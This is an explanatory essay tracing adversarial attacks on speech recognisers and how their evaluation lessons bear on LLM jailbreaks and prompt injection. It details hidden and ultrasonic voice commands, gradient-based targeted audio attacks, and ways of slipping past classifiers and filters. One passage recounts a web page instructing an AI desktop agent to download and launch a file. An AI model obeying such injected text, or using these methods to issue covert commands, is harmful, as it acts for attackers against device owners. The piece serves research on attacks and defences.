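# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition, and which of their lessons language model safety research kept, lost and relearned

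## Speech recognition, adversarial inputs and how a defence is tested

An adversarial attack on speech recognition is a sound designed to make a machine transcribe it wrongly, often as a command that nobody in the room hears as one. Researchers published most of the basic attacks between about 2015 and 2021, when phones and household assistants began to listen all the time for spoken commands. In the same period, they and researchers working on images learned that a defence can do very well in its inventors' tests and fail badly in someone else's. From 2022, the same kind of problem appeared in text attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

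### From sound to text

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Its input is a long list of numbers that measure the sound wave. DeepSpeech, which Carlini and Wagner attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), takes 16,000 measurements per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) lists four stages in converting the recording to text: pre-processing, feature extraction, prediction and post-processing.

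Pre-processing removes sound that cannot be speech, namely frequencies outside the range of the human voice and stretches too quiet to matter. The filter is crude, and any noise that is loud enough and within that frequency range passes through.

The recogniser then cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of features. For years the usual features were mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) divides their computation into four steps. First, a Fourier transform measures the frame's energy at each frequency. Second, a bank of filters groups those energies into bands on the mel scale, which is a scale of pitch modelled on the ear. A frequency of $f$ hertz sits at $2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$ mels, so the range from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers about 520 mels while the range from 7,000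 to 8,000 covers fewer than 140, and the features keep much more detail at low frequencies. The third step takes a logarithm, because perceived loudness grows far more slowly than physical intensity (by *SoK*'s figure, a sound must be eight times as intense to seem twice as loud). Finally, another transform describes the shape of the resulting curve with coefficients, and only a few of these are kept. Neural networks work well without this last step, and newer recognisers increasingly skip it, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*.

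This stage discards so much information that many different sounds produce nearly the same features. As Chen and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows the features of a command can search for a sound that closely matches them but that people cannot make out.

In the third stage, a neural network uses the features to assign each character a probability in every frame. The characters are the letters, the space and a "blank" that stands for no new letter. Decoding turns these probabilities into text. DeepSpeech merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so the frame-by-frame string "ll-o-cckk", where hyphens mark blanks, becomes "lock". This lets slow and fast speech produce the same word.

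Many strings collapse into the same word, so the word's probability is the sum of theirs. Picking the most likely character in each frame can therefore give the wrong answer. If each of two frames gives the blank a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4, the most likely single string is two blanks, at 0.36, which decodes to nothing. But "aa", "a-" and "-a" all decode to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64. Practical recognisers therefore search through many candidate strings at once, usually using statistics about which words tend to follow which. In a voice assistant, other software then matches the finished text to an action, such as placing a call or unlocking a door.

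### Following the gradient

Engineers train the network using a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct transcription. They compute the loss's gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number in the network increases. They then move every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which improves the network slightly. Repeating this many times over many hours of transcribed speech produces a recogniser.

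An attacker can use the same calculation with the roles exchanged. A magazine article from 2018, The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, describes the exchange neatly: training holds the recording fixed and changes the model, while an attack holds the model fixed and changes the recording. The attacker picks a sentence $t$, asks how the loss for that sentence depends on each sample of the recording $x$, and nudges all the samples accordingly. In the notation of Abdullah and colleagues, the search looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

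$$\ell(f(x+\delta),\, t) + c \cdot \|\delta\|,$$

where $f$ is the recogniser, the first term measures how far its output is from the attacker's sentence, the second measures the size of the change, and $c$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change small. One second of sound offers 16,000 numbers to adjust, and none of them has to move far. The properties that make neural networks easy to train, Abdullah and colleagues remark, also make them easy to attack.

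An attacker who cannot see inside the model can still estimate the gradient by altering an input slightly, submitting it and observing how the scores change, though this takes many more attempts.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model give a wrong output, often one the attacker chose. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for an input that the model handles correctly plus a change too small for people to notice, because the work that made the subject famous altered photographs in this way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred the broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counting any input supplied by an adversary, however much it differs from an innocent original. The broad definition covers both a burst of mangled noise that a phone transcribes as "OK Google" and a cunning request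 typed to a chatbot, whereas the narrow one fits the noise badly and the request not at all.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce the output the attacker wants. For a recording of the word "lock", any other transcription is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack may need "open", which is probably harder to get than "clock". Untargeted errors in speech recognition are seldom useful to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner observe that making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does little to help anybody. Researchers are therefore interested in targeted transcription attacks, which change a recording so that the recogniser outputs a sentence the attacker chose.

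White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may include probabilities or just the final text. Alexa and Siri are black boxes to outsiders because Amazon and Apple keep their workings secret. An attacker can try to get around this by building the input against a model they own and hoping that it also works against the target, which is called transfer. Transfer often works with images, but researchers disagreed about speech. Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks built by gradient search almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser trained on the same data with the same settings. Chen and colleagues did transfer such attacks, including from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft service, and suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the target phrase was only faintly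 present in the recordings.

An attack is easier when the attacker can give the recogniser an audio file directly. An attack over the air goes through a loudspeaker and a microphone, and echoes, background noise and imperfect hardware can erase a finely tuned change.

### Putting a defence to the test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) first ask anyone proposing a defence for a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, there may be no experiment that could disprove the claim that the defence works.

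Suppose an attacker wants a voice assistant to unlock a door, knows which recogniser it runs, and can play any sound through the television that would not make the people in the room suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues discuss almost this case, and whether stealth helps the attacker depends on details that are easy to overlook. If the assistant confirms each command aloud, a stealthy sound gains the attacker little, because the reply alerts the people in the room. If nobody is at home, the attacker needs no stealth and can play the command in plain English. In their extreme case, a thief has stolen a phone that unlocks by face recognition and can put anything in front of the camera.

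Once the threat model is fixed, the tester attacks the complete defended system with attacks designed for that defence, since older attacks are tuned to older defences. The main result is the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. The tester should also report how much the defence disrupts ordinary use, because a recogniser that rejects every recording is secure but useless. A detector that blocks suspicious audio will stop more attacks at stricter settings, but it will also block more legitimate customers.

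Reporting each attack's success rate separately can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack works on half of the test recordings and another works on the other half. Each scores 50%, but a real attacker can try both, so the defence has failed on every recording. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a recording as a failure if any of the attacks works on it.

### Why the strongest attacker counts

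Ordinary tests of a speech recogniser estimate its average error rate on typical speech. That is a poor guide to security, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for one may still find it, and can then use it repeatedly or put it in a popular video that plays to thousands of phones at once.

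The relevant figure is the success rate of the best attack that the threat model allows. Nobody can try every attack, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on that figure. If the measured rate is zero, the defence may be strong, or the tester may have designed the attacks badly.

Cryptographers had long ago settled how much to assume an attacker knows. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed the same idea more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system." In the modern version, as given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must depend only on the choice of keys, and everything else counts as public.

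In machine learning this means testing against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input would qualify, but a fixed secret adjustment to the model's outputs would not, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

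Who moves first also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to go first, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a new model on them. The maker of a product on sale usually has to move first, which gives attackers time to study the defence. A test that replays a fixed collection of old attacks measures the case that is easier for the defender, where the attacker has already moved.

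### From voice commands to language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. Early jailbreaks often just described an imaginary scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who places instructions in text that the model reads while working for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this version of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it "indirect prompt injection". They found that instructions on a web page the user had open could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, even if the user could not see the text.

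People use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, and the software developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The simplest way to distinguish them is by attacker and target, since a jailbreak is an attack by the user on the developer and a prompt injection is an attack by an outsider on the user.

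Both have a counterpart in the hidden voice command, a sound that a device carries out as a spoken command but that a listener does not understand or notice. Prompt injection is similar in that a stranger can give the order. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues described voice as "a broadcast channel open to any attacker" who can make a sound near the device. A web page is also such a channel. Willison reported a 2024 demonstration in which a page contained the words "Hey Computer" and an instruction to download and launch a file, addressed to an AI agent that controlled a desktop computer. Played through a loudspeaker, the same words would be a voice command from a stranger. NIST attributes many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A voice assistant also receives both through one channel, since its microphone picks up the television as well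 as the owner.

A jailbreak resembles a hidden voice command in that both get a system to respond to input its makers meant it to ignore or refuse. The voice assistant acts on noise, and the chatbot answers a version of a request it was meant to turn down. The parallel is looser here, because a hidden command has to get past the people in the room, whereas someone typing a jailbreak has no bystander to deceive and is closer to the thief with the stolen phone.

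In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, wrote that the lessons of adversarial machine learning "seem to have been overlooked" in work on language models. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote the 2019 guide to testing and the 2016 and 2018 attacks on speech, so the knowledge had not been lost. Is the charge still right, and if so, why did researchers facing such similar problems, who had recently seen defences fail, go back to tests they had reason to distrust? Or did the earlier work find so few defences that held that there was less to forget than the charge implies?

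## 2015 to 2019: commands that devices obey and people do not understand

In 2015, saying "OK Google" activated Google Now, the voice assistant on Android phones. Users had noticed that "cocaine noodles" often activated it too. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues named their paper *Cocaine Noodles* (2015) after this mistake. They asked whether an attacker could cause such mistakes on purpose, using sounds that people would not recognize as speech.

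In one imagined attack, a lift's loudspeaker plays a strange noise that the passengers ignore. A passenger's phone recognises it as a command and texts a premium-rate number or opens a web page that installs malware. A government could also play such a noise at a demonstration to make the phones in the crowd identify their owners.

To produce the noise, Vaidya and colleagues reduced a spoken command to its MFCCs, the features the recogniser works from, and then reversed the computation to turn them back into sound, with noise replacing the lost detail. The rebuilt sound keeps what the recogniser needs but loses much of what people use to understand speech. Four settings, including the length of the time window and the number of coefficients, control how much is lost.

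Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105. The team then favoured the ones that paid listeners on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, found hard to understand. Every command they selected worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the speakers. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. For the mangled version, listeners wrote phrases such as "cookie coo coo", "ok cocoa" and "Seek approval", although one came close with "Open Google". Familiar content was harder to hide, and more listeners recognised a command to open Facebook than one to open the less popular site xkcd.com.

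### Any sound that people do not hear as speech

A year later all four authors were part of the larger team behind *Hidden Voice Commands*, which gave the problem a formal statement. Let $f$ be the recogniser, $y$ the text of the command, and $A$ the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. The attacker has to find

$$x \in A \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) = y.$$

A hidden command $x$ does not have to be close to an ordinary recording. It can be any hiss or crackle, much as a jailbreak can be any text. When an attack slightly alters a photograph or, from 2017, a recording, a computer can check that the change is small. But no formula determines which sounds belong to $A$, so only listeners can judge. Testing the attack therefore takes two experiments, one on devices and one on people, and the second proved harder to do well.

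### Phones, listeners and "call 911"

Carlini and colleagues used the 2015 method for their black-box attack, but under more realistic conditions. In a conference room, they played three commands over background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall, about three metres from an iPhone and an Android phone that both ran Google's recogniser. Mechanical Turk workers transcribed the same commands and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription had the right meaning, without knowing whether the worker had heard a normal or a mangled ("obfuscated") version.

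| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | Listeners, normal | Listeners, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The obfuscated "OK Google" was close to ideal for an attacker, since the phones recognised it at least as well as the normal version and most people did not understand it. The airplane mode command worked less than half the time, but an attacker who can repeat the sound may still succeed. The phones stopped recognising speech beyond 3.5 metres, so the attacker needs a loudspeaker near the target.

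The attack failed with "Call 911". Phones recognised the obfuscated command less than half as often as the normal recording, and listeners understood it slightly better. The researchers had chosen this version because they believed it was unintelligible. They blame the difficulty of managing priming, the effect by which people who know what a garbled recording contains can suddenly hear it. Priming alone should have made the clip seem clearer to them than it was, so perhaps they allowed for it and overcorrected. They also suggest that American listeners may be quick to recognise a phrase this familiar.

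People who know what a clip says are poor judges of what a stranger will hear. Carlini and colleagues concluded that they should have tested clips on several rounds of new listeners before choosing one, and noted that any attacker could do the same. The failed clip, "call 911", also raised the average share of obfuscated commands that listeners understood from about 24% to 41%.

### Computing a command from the model

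The white-box attack targeted CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser that uses a statistical model instead of a neural network. Sphinx describes each frame of sound with 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs, 13 that measure how those are changing, and 13 that measure how the change is changing. It divides every phoneme, a basic speech sound such as the "t" in "two", into three states, a beginning, a middle and an end. For each state it stores which combinations of the 39 numbers are likely, and it searches for the sequence of states that best fits the audio.

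Carlini and colleagues first used a gradient search to find sounds whose features matched those of a spoken command. The results were no better than those of the black-box attack. They then stopped imitating a particular recording and instead chose the feature values that Sphinx would score highest for the command's sequence of states. They also cut each phoneme to about four frames, where a human speaker might take a dozen. Shortening phonemes makes speech harder for people to understand but affects Sphinx fairly little.

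The new sounds worked as audio files but failed when played through a loudspeaker, because the search tended to produce sudden spikes that no speaker membrane can move fast enough to reproduce. Penalising the spikes helped, but not enough, so the researchers included the loudspeaker in the search. The program played each candidate, recorded it, compared the recording's features with the desired ones, and adjusted its target by the difference. The command "okay google, take a picture" lasts roughly one second and took about 32 hours to compute.

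Sphinx recognised the finished command in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away in a nearly silent room. The researchers judged only 1 of 377 human transcriptions of the white-box commands correct, compared with 74% for normal speech. Three quarters of the white-box transcriptions contained none of the words in the real phrase. In another test, listeners heard a white-box command between two ordinary spoken sentences, and only 24% tried to transcribe it.

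This was strong evidence that a machine could obey a sound that meant nothing to people, but weaker evidence of a practical threat, because the attacker needed access to the recogniser's internals and had to tune the command to one loudspeaker. Once tuned, the same file would keep working on that loudspeaker.

### What listeners could make out

How unintelligible the commands were depends on how listeners' answers are scored. When Carlini and colleagues counted a listener as successful for getting at least half of the phonemes right, the success rate rose from 1 in 377 to 37 in 377 (10%) for the white-box commands and from 24% to 47% for the black-box airplane command.

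Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, used the original white-box code to make new commands from well-known phrases, and confirmed that almost nobody could transcribe them. Listeners did better on easier tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Asked which of two clips contained English, when one was the other played backwards, they chose correctly 70.6% of the time, and 68.9% of the time with the clips from 2016. Other listeners heard "It is no use crying over spilled" in this mangled form and chose the next word. Even those who played a clip only once, before seeing the options, were right 69.8% of the time. Listeners also solved 64.6% of simple sums.

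Someone who knew the answer about 41% of the time and guessed otherwise would score 70.6%, so these listeners still missed a great deal. They also knew, unlike the passengers in the lift, that the sounds might contain hidden messages. The commands were well hidden from people who were not expecting them, but less so from people who were listening for them. However, Lepori and Firestone point out that an owner who merely suspects a command could check the device or switch it off.

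### Warnings, puzzles and filters

Carlini and colleagues knew of no device in 2016 that defended against such commands, so they examined several possible defences themselves.

The simplest defense is for the device to beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command. Vaidya and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker could drown out an assistant's spoken reply with noise. The 2016 team studied a subtler method, cancelling the beep with an exactly opposite sound wave. This is very hard because people have two ears, and a wave that cancels the beep at one ear usually arrives at the wrong moment for the other. By their calculation, removing 90% of a typical beep would require the attacker to be accurate to within about three inches. The defense's main weakness is that the user may ignore the beep or be in another room.

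A stronger defence asks the user to confirm the command, but if the answer is always "yes", the attacker can hide a "yes" in the noise too. The researchers therefore considered audio CAPTCHAs, spoken puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for computers. They ran 50 puzzles from each of two existing systems through Google's speech recogniser. It perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of the puzzles from Google's system and more than half of those from the other. People find these puzzles difficult, so the defence could stop more owners than attackers.

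The third defence, a filter, randomly deletes some of the measurements that make up a recording. Ordinary speech contains more detail than the recogniser needs, whereas an obfuscated command contains barely enough to be understood. Keeping 80% of the measurements cut the recognition of hidden commands from 41.74% to 7.49%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary speech by 14.35%, which the researchers considered too much. Keeping 92% reduced accuracy on ordinary speech by only 1.06% and cut the recognition of hidden commands to 26.60%.

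Carlini and colleagues called the second setting a "sweet spot" and wrote that such filters could let normal speech through "while effectively eliminating hidden voice commands". Their figures do not support that claim, since about 64% of the commands that had worked before filtering still worked at the setting users could tolerate. These were also black-box commands that nobody had adjusted to survive a filter.

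### A detector and an unfamiliar attack

The best results came from a classifier, a small model that decides whether a sound is normal speech or a hidden command before the device acts on it. The researchers trained it on ordinary sentences and on black-box commands made from the same collection of recordings. They split the data into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. The classifier caught 99.8% of the hidden commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the ordinary sentences.

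The classifier was tested on new sentences, but the same program had mangled every hidden command in both the training and the test data, so the classifier only had to learn what that program does to sound.

The researchers then tried 51 white-box commands, none of which they had used in training. The detection rate dropped from 99.8% to 69.3%. At those rates, the classifier would miss 2 of every 1,000 hidden commands of the familiar kind and 307 of every 1,000 of the unfamiliar kind. With only 51 commands the second figure is imprecise, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, which is still far below 99.8%. The classifier generalised better to ordinary speech, rejecting only 0.8% of the speech from a different collection with many regional accents.

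The white-box commands were optimised for Sphinx, not to evade the classifier, and they got past it because they happened to sound different from its training examples. An attacker who knew about the classifier could test candidates against it and keep only those it accepted. The 69.3% therefore measures how the classifier handles unfamiliar commands, and is weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker trying to evade it.

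Carlini and colleagues themselves warned that they had not proved their defences secure and that an adversary might build commands "engineered to withstand filtering and defeat classifiers". They thought this would take some effort, because the attacker cannot predict which measurements the filter will delete and because both of their attacks strongly affected the features the classifier used. They left the attempt to future work. The warning and the lower detection rate appear in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives only the 99.8% figure.

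Three years later, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) dismissed the classifier as "impractical and brittle" in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. They argued that it would reject too many legitimate commands but did not test it either.

### Commands above the range of hearing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed in *DolphinAttack* that devices can obey commands people cannot hear. They sent commands as ultrasound, above the 20,000 hertz limit of human hearing, and the devices' own microphones turned them back into speech. Vaidya and colleagues had assumed in 2015 that a command must be audible, because phones filter out frequencies beyond those of the human voice.

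The trick depends on a small imperfection. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound that reaches it, but a real one adds a little of the square of that sound:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2.$$

Let $m(t)$ be the recorded command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$, and plays

$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

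If $f_c$ is high enough, every part of this signal lies above 20,000 hertz and nobody hears it. Because $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, its square is

$$s_{\text{in}}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m)^2\cos(4\pi f_c t).$$

The second term is centred on twice the ultrasonic frequency, and the device's filter removes it. The first term expands to $\tfrac{1}{2} + m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, which is a constant, the command $m$ at its ordinary pitch, and some distortion. The filter comes after the microphone, so the command is already at speech frequencies when it reaches the filter and passes through.

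In this attack, unlike the earlier ones, the recogniser receives recognisable speech and transcribes it correctly. Training a better model would therefore not help, and might make the attack more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 types of device, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi, and it worked to some degree on nearly all of them. Its maximum range varied by device from 2 centimetres to 1.75 metres. It worked on an Echo from 1.65 metres, so an attacker could use a loudspeaker hidden in the same room. Their laboratory equipment produced 125 decibels at 10 centimetres. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, worked from up to 27 centimetres. Background noise weakened the attack. An Apple Watch accepted "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, and 30% of the time with street noise.

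Siri was supposed to wake only when its owner said "Hey Siri", but once awake it accepted commands in any voice. The researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, of which 35 woke it. They also built a working "Hey Siri" by joining pieces of "he", "cake", "city" and "carry", so an attacker might need only a few recorded words from the owner.

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not pick up ultrasound. Apple's iPhone 6 Plus came close to this. Ultrasonic commands woke it only from 2 centimetres away, and it never carried out a full command. The newer iPhone 7 Plus carried out commands from 18 centimetres, so whatever protected the older phone had evidently not become standard.

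Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", five normal and five sent by ultrasound. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but only seven were attacks, and they came from the same equipment and the same two speech synthesisers as the training examples. A detector that caught two thirds of attacks would still get seven out of seven about 6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues presented the result as a sign that detection was feasible, and the test can't support a much stronger claim.

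A later detector, EarArray (2021), relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy. This physical difference is a better basis for detection than a handful of examples, because an attacker can change the recording but not how quickly ultrasound fades in air.

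### Different sounds, the same features

Abdullah and colleagues found another weakness outside the learned model, in feature extraction. The Fourier transform describes each frequency in a short stretch of sound with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Most recognisers keep only the magnitude, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give 5, so sounds with quite different waveforms can give the recogniser the same features.

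Their most useful distortion cuts a recording into pieces a few milliseconds long and plays each piece backwards. This leaves the magnitudes within a piece unchanged but makes the wave jump at every join, which people hear as harsh noise. Another replaces $a$ and $b$ with random numbers that give the same magnitude. The researchers could also speed up the speech or add loud high-pitched tones, which the recogniser filters out.

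None of this required knowledge of the model. The attack by Abdullah and colleagues worked on all 12 systems they tried, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and finding a working command for a commercial system took fewer than ten queries. They generated candidates in fractions of a second and succeeded with different loudspeakers and microphones, whereas the white-box attack of 2016 had needed 32 hours and a particular loudspeaker. When the commands were played over the air from about 30 centimetres, six systems each recognised two to four of the four commands, though one did so only after the researchers switched to less distorted versions. A seventh, DeepSpeech, recognised 15 out of 15.

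They also tried a possible defence, a standard program that separates speech from background noise so that a device can ignore the noise. It identified speech in all 36 attack recordings they gave it. They argued that making the recogniser more robust would not help much either, because the features it receives are almost the same with or without an attack.

Their evidence that people cannot understand the commands is thin. They ran no listening test, and criticised the 2016 test for not controlling for the workers' age, first language or audio equipment. They relied instead on published hearing research suggesting that people struggle with broken-up sound, and called a small study of their own redundant. To choose the final commands, they recommended that an attacker listen to about ten of the most distorted versions and pick the worst-sounding one. Carlini and colleagues had similarly relied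 on their own listening for "call 911". The 2019 results show convincingly that machines accept these sounds, but nobody has measured how many people would understand them.

Meanwhile, manufacturers began checking who was speaking. Google and Apple offered this as an option by 2016, and makers of home assistants were introducing it by 2019. Abdullah and colleagues therefore included two Microsoft speaker recognition services among their 12 targets. Both accepted distorted recordings as the voice of the original speaker, because the distortions preserve the features that identify a voice. The researchers submitted these recordings as files. A real attacker would first need a recording of the device's owner.

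## 2017 to 2021: making a recording transcribe as any chosen sentence

Hidden voice commands sounded like noise or were inaudible. Image researchers already had a subtler attack, in which they changed a photograph so slightly that nobody noticed, but a classifier gave it whatever label they had chosen. In 2017 nobody had yet done the same with a recording of speech, and an early attempt mostly failed.

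*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to use gradients to raise a recogniser's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct text. The rate's own gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the rate counts whole words and so stays the same while the recording changes a little, then jumps. Houdini multiplies the rate by a smooth quantity that depends on the gap between the model's score for the correct text and its score for the text it outputs, and the product has a usable gradient.

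On a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, the method produced 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack on the ordinary training loss, at the smallest distortion tested. About 100 people could tell the altered recordings from the originals 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Google Voice also mistranscribed some of the altered recordings when the researchers played them to an Android phone. For example, it transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted".

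Making the system produce a chosen wrong sentence was harder. The researchers tried to make a recording of "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness" transcribe as the similar-sounding "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness", but got "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser". They came closer when the target sounded more like the original, but still missed it. They concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on speech than on images.

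Carlini and Wagner quoted that remark in the introduction to their 2018 paper and then showed it was wrong, at least for an attacker who knows the model and can give it an audio file directly. Cisse and colleagues had found the limits of one attack, which was weak evidence of how robust speech recognisers were.

### A loss for a whole sentence

DeepSpeech's engineers trained the recogniser with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, and an attacker can reuse that loss to measure how far the recogniser is from producing the chosen sentence.

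Each frame-by-frame string that decodes to a text is an alignment of that text. Suppose that the only characters are "a", "b" and the blank, and that a recording has three frames with these probabilities:

| Frame | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments spell "ab". Multiplying the probabilities along each one gives:

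| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| a b b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| a b blank | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.048 |
| a blank b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| blank a b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |
| Total | | 0.531 |

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total, $-\ln 0.531 \approx 0.63$. In general, for a recording $x$ and a text $t$,

$$\text{CTC}(x,t) = -\ln \sum_{\pi} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i},$$

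where $\pi$ runs over the alignments of $t$ and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives, in frame $i$, to the character that the alignment puts there.

An attacker who wants this recording to transcribe as "ba" computes the same sum for "ba". The five alignments add up to only 0.028, so the loss is 3.58, and the attacker changes the recording to lower that loss. A real sentence has far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming gets the same total by going through the frames in order and keeping a running sum for each partial spelling.

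An attack that minimises this loss keeps altering a recording that already transcribes as the chosen sentence, because the loss reaches zero only when the probability of the text reaches 1. In the example, "ab" has more than half of the total probability, so a decoder that finds the most likely text already outputs it, but the loss is still 0.63.

### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest change $\delta$ that makes the recogniser output exactly $t$. They measured loudness by the largest sample in the change, compared with the largest sample in the original recording:

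$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

If the loudest sample of the recording is 10,000 and the largest change to any sample is 282, the distortion is −31 decibels (dB). More negative numbers mean quieter changes.

The requirement that the output be exactly $t$ is either met or not, so gradient descent cannot work with it directly. The usual remedy is to minimise the loudness plus $c$ times a loss. That tends to oscillate here, because the loudness depends only on the largest sample, and pushing that one down can simply leave another on top. So they minimised the total energy of the change instead and treated loudness as a limit:

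$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

They started with a large limit $\tau$ and searched until they found a change that worked. Then they lowered $\tau$ and continued from that change, repeating this until the search found nothing more. At every step they computed the gradient from the loss back through the network and the feature extraction to the individual samples. They adjusted the entire recording at once, whereas the white-box attack of 2016 had built its commands one frame at a time.

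The researchers tested the attack on 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences as targets for each. A single misspelling counted as failure. The attack succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, meaning that the added sound's peak was about 2.8% as high as the original recording's. Most results lay between −15 dB (18%) and −45 dB (0.6%). One recording took about an hour on a single graphics processor, or a few minutes each when the researchers processed ten together.

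They then replaced the CTC loss with one that stops rewarding the search once a character has won. If $y$ holds the network's outputs for one frame and $t$ is now the character wanted in that frame, the refined loss is

$$\ell(y,t) = \max\Bigl(\max_{t' \neq t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\Bigr).$$

(The paper prints the two terms inside the outer maximum in the opposite order, which contradicts its explanation.) The loss is positive when another character scores higher than the wanted one, and zero once the wanted one scores highest. In the three-frame example with the alignment "a b b", the wanted character scores highest in every frame, so the refined loss is zero, whereas the CTC loss was 0.63.

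This version needs a fixed alignment, so the researchers took one from a recording that the first attack had produced. They also gave each frame its own $c$, because some characters are harder to force than others and a single value would have to be large enough for the hardest. The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, meaning that the added noise peaked at about 1.3% of the original recording's peak.

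The refined attack is guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding, which takes the most likely character in each frame. Practical recognisers use a wider search, and their output often moved towards the target sentence without matching it.

The researchers also made DeepSpeech output 50 characters per second of audio, its maximum, with a mean perturbation of −18 dB. They made five-second clips of classical music transcribe as sentences with a perturbation of −20 dB. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took a perturbation quieter than −45 dB. This helps to explain why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can make DeepSpeech ignore the sounds that do not fit the chosen sentence and keep the rest.

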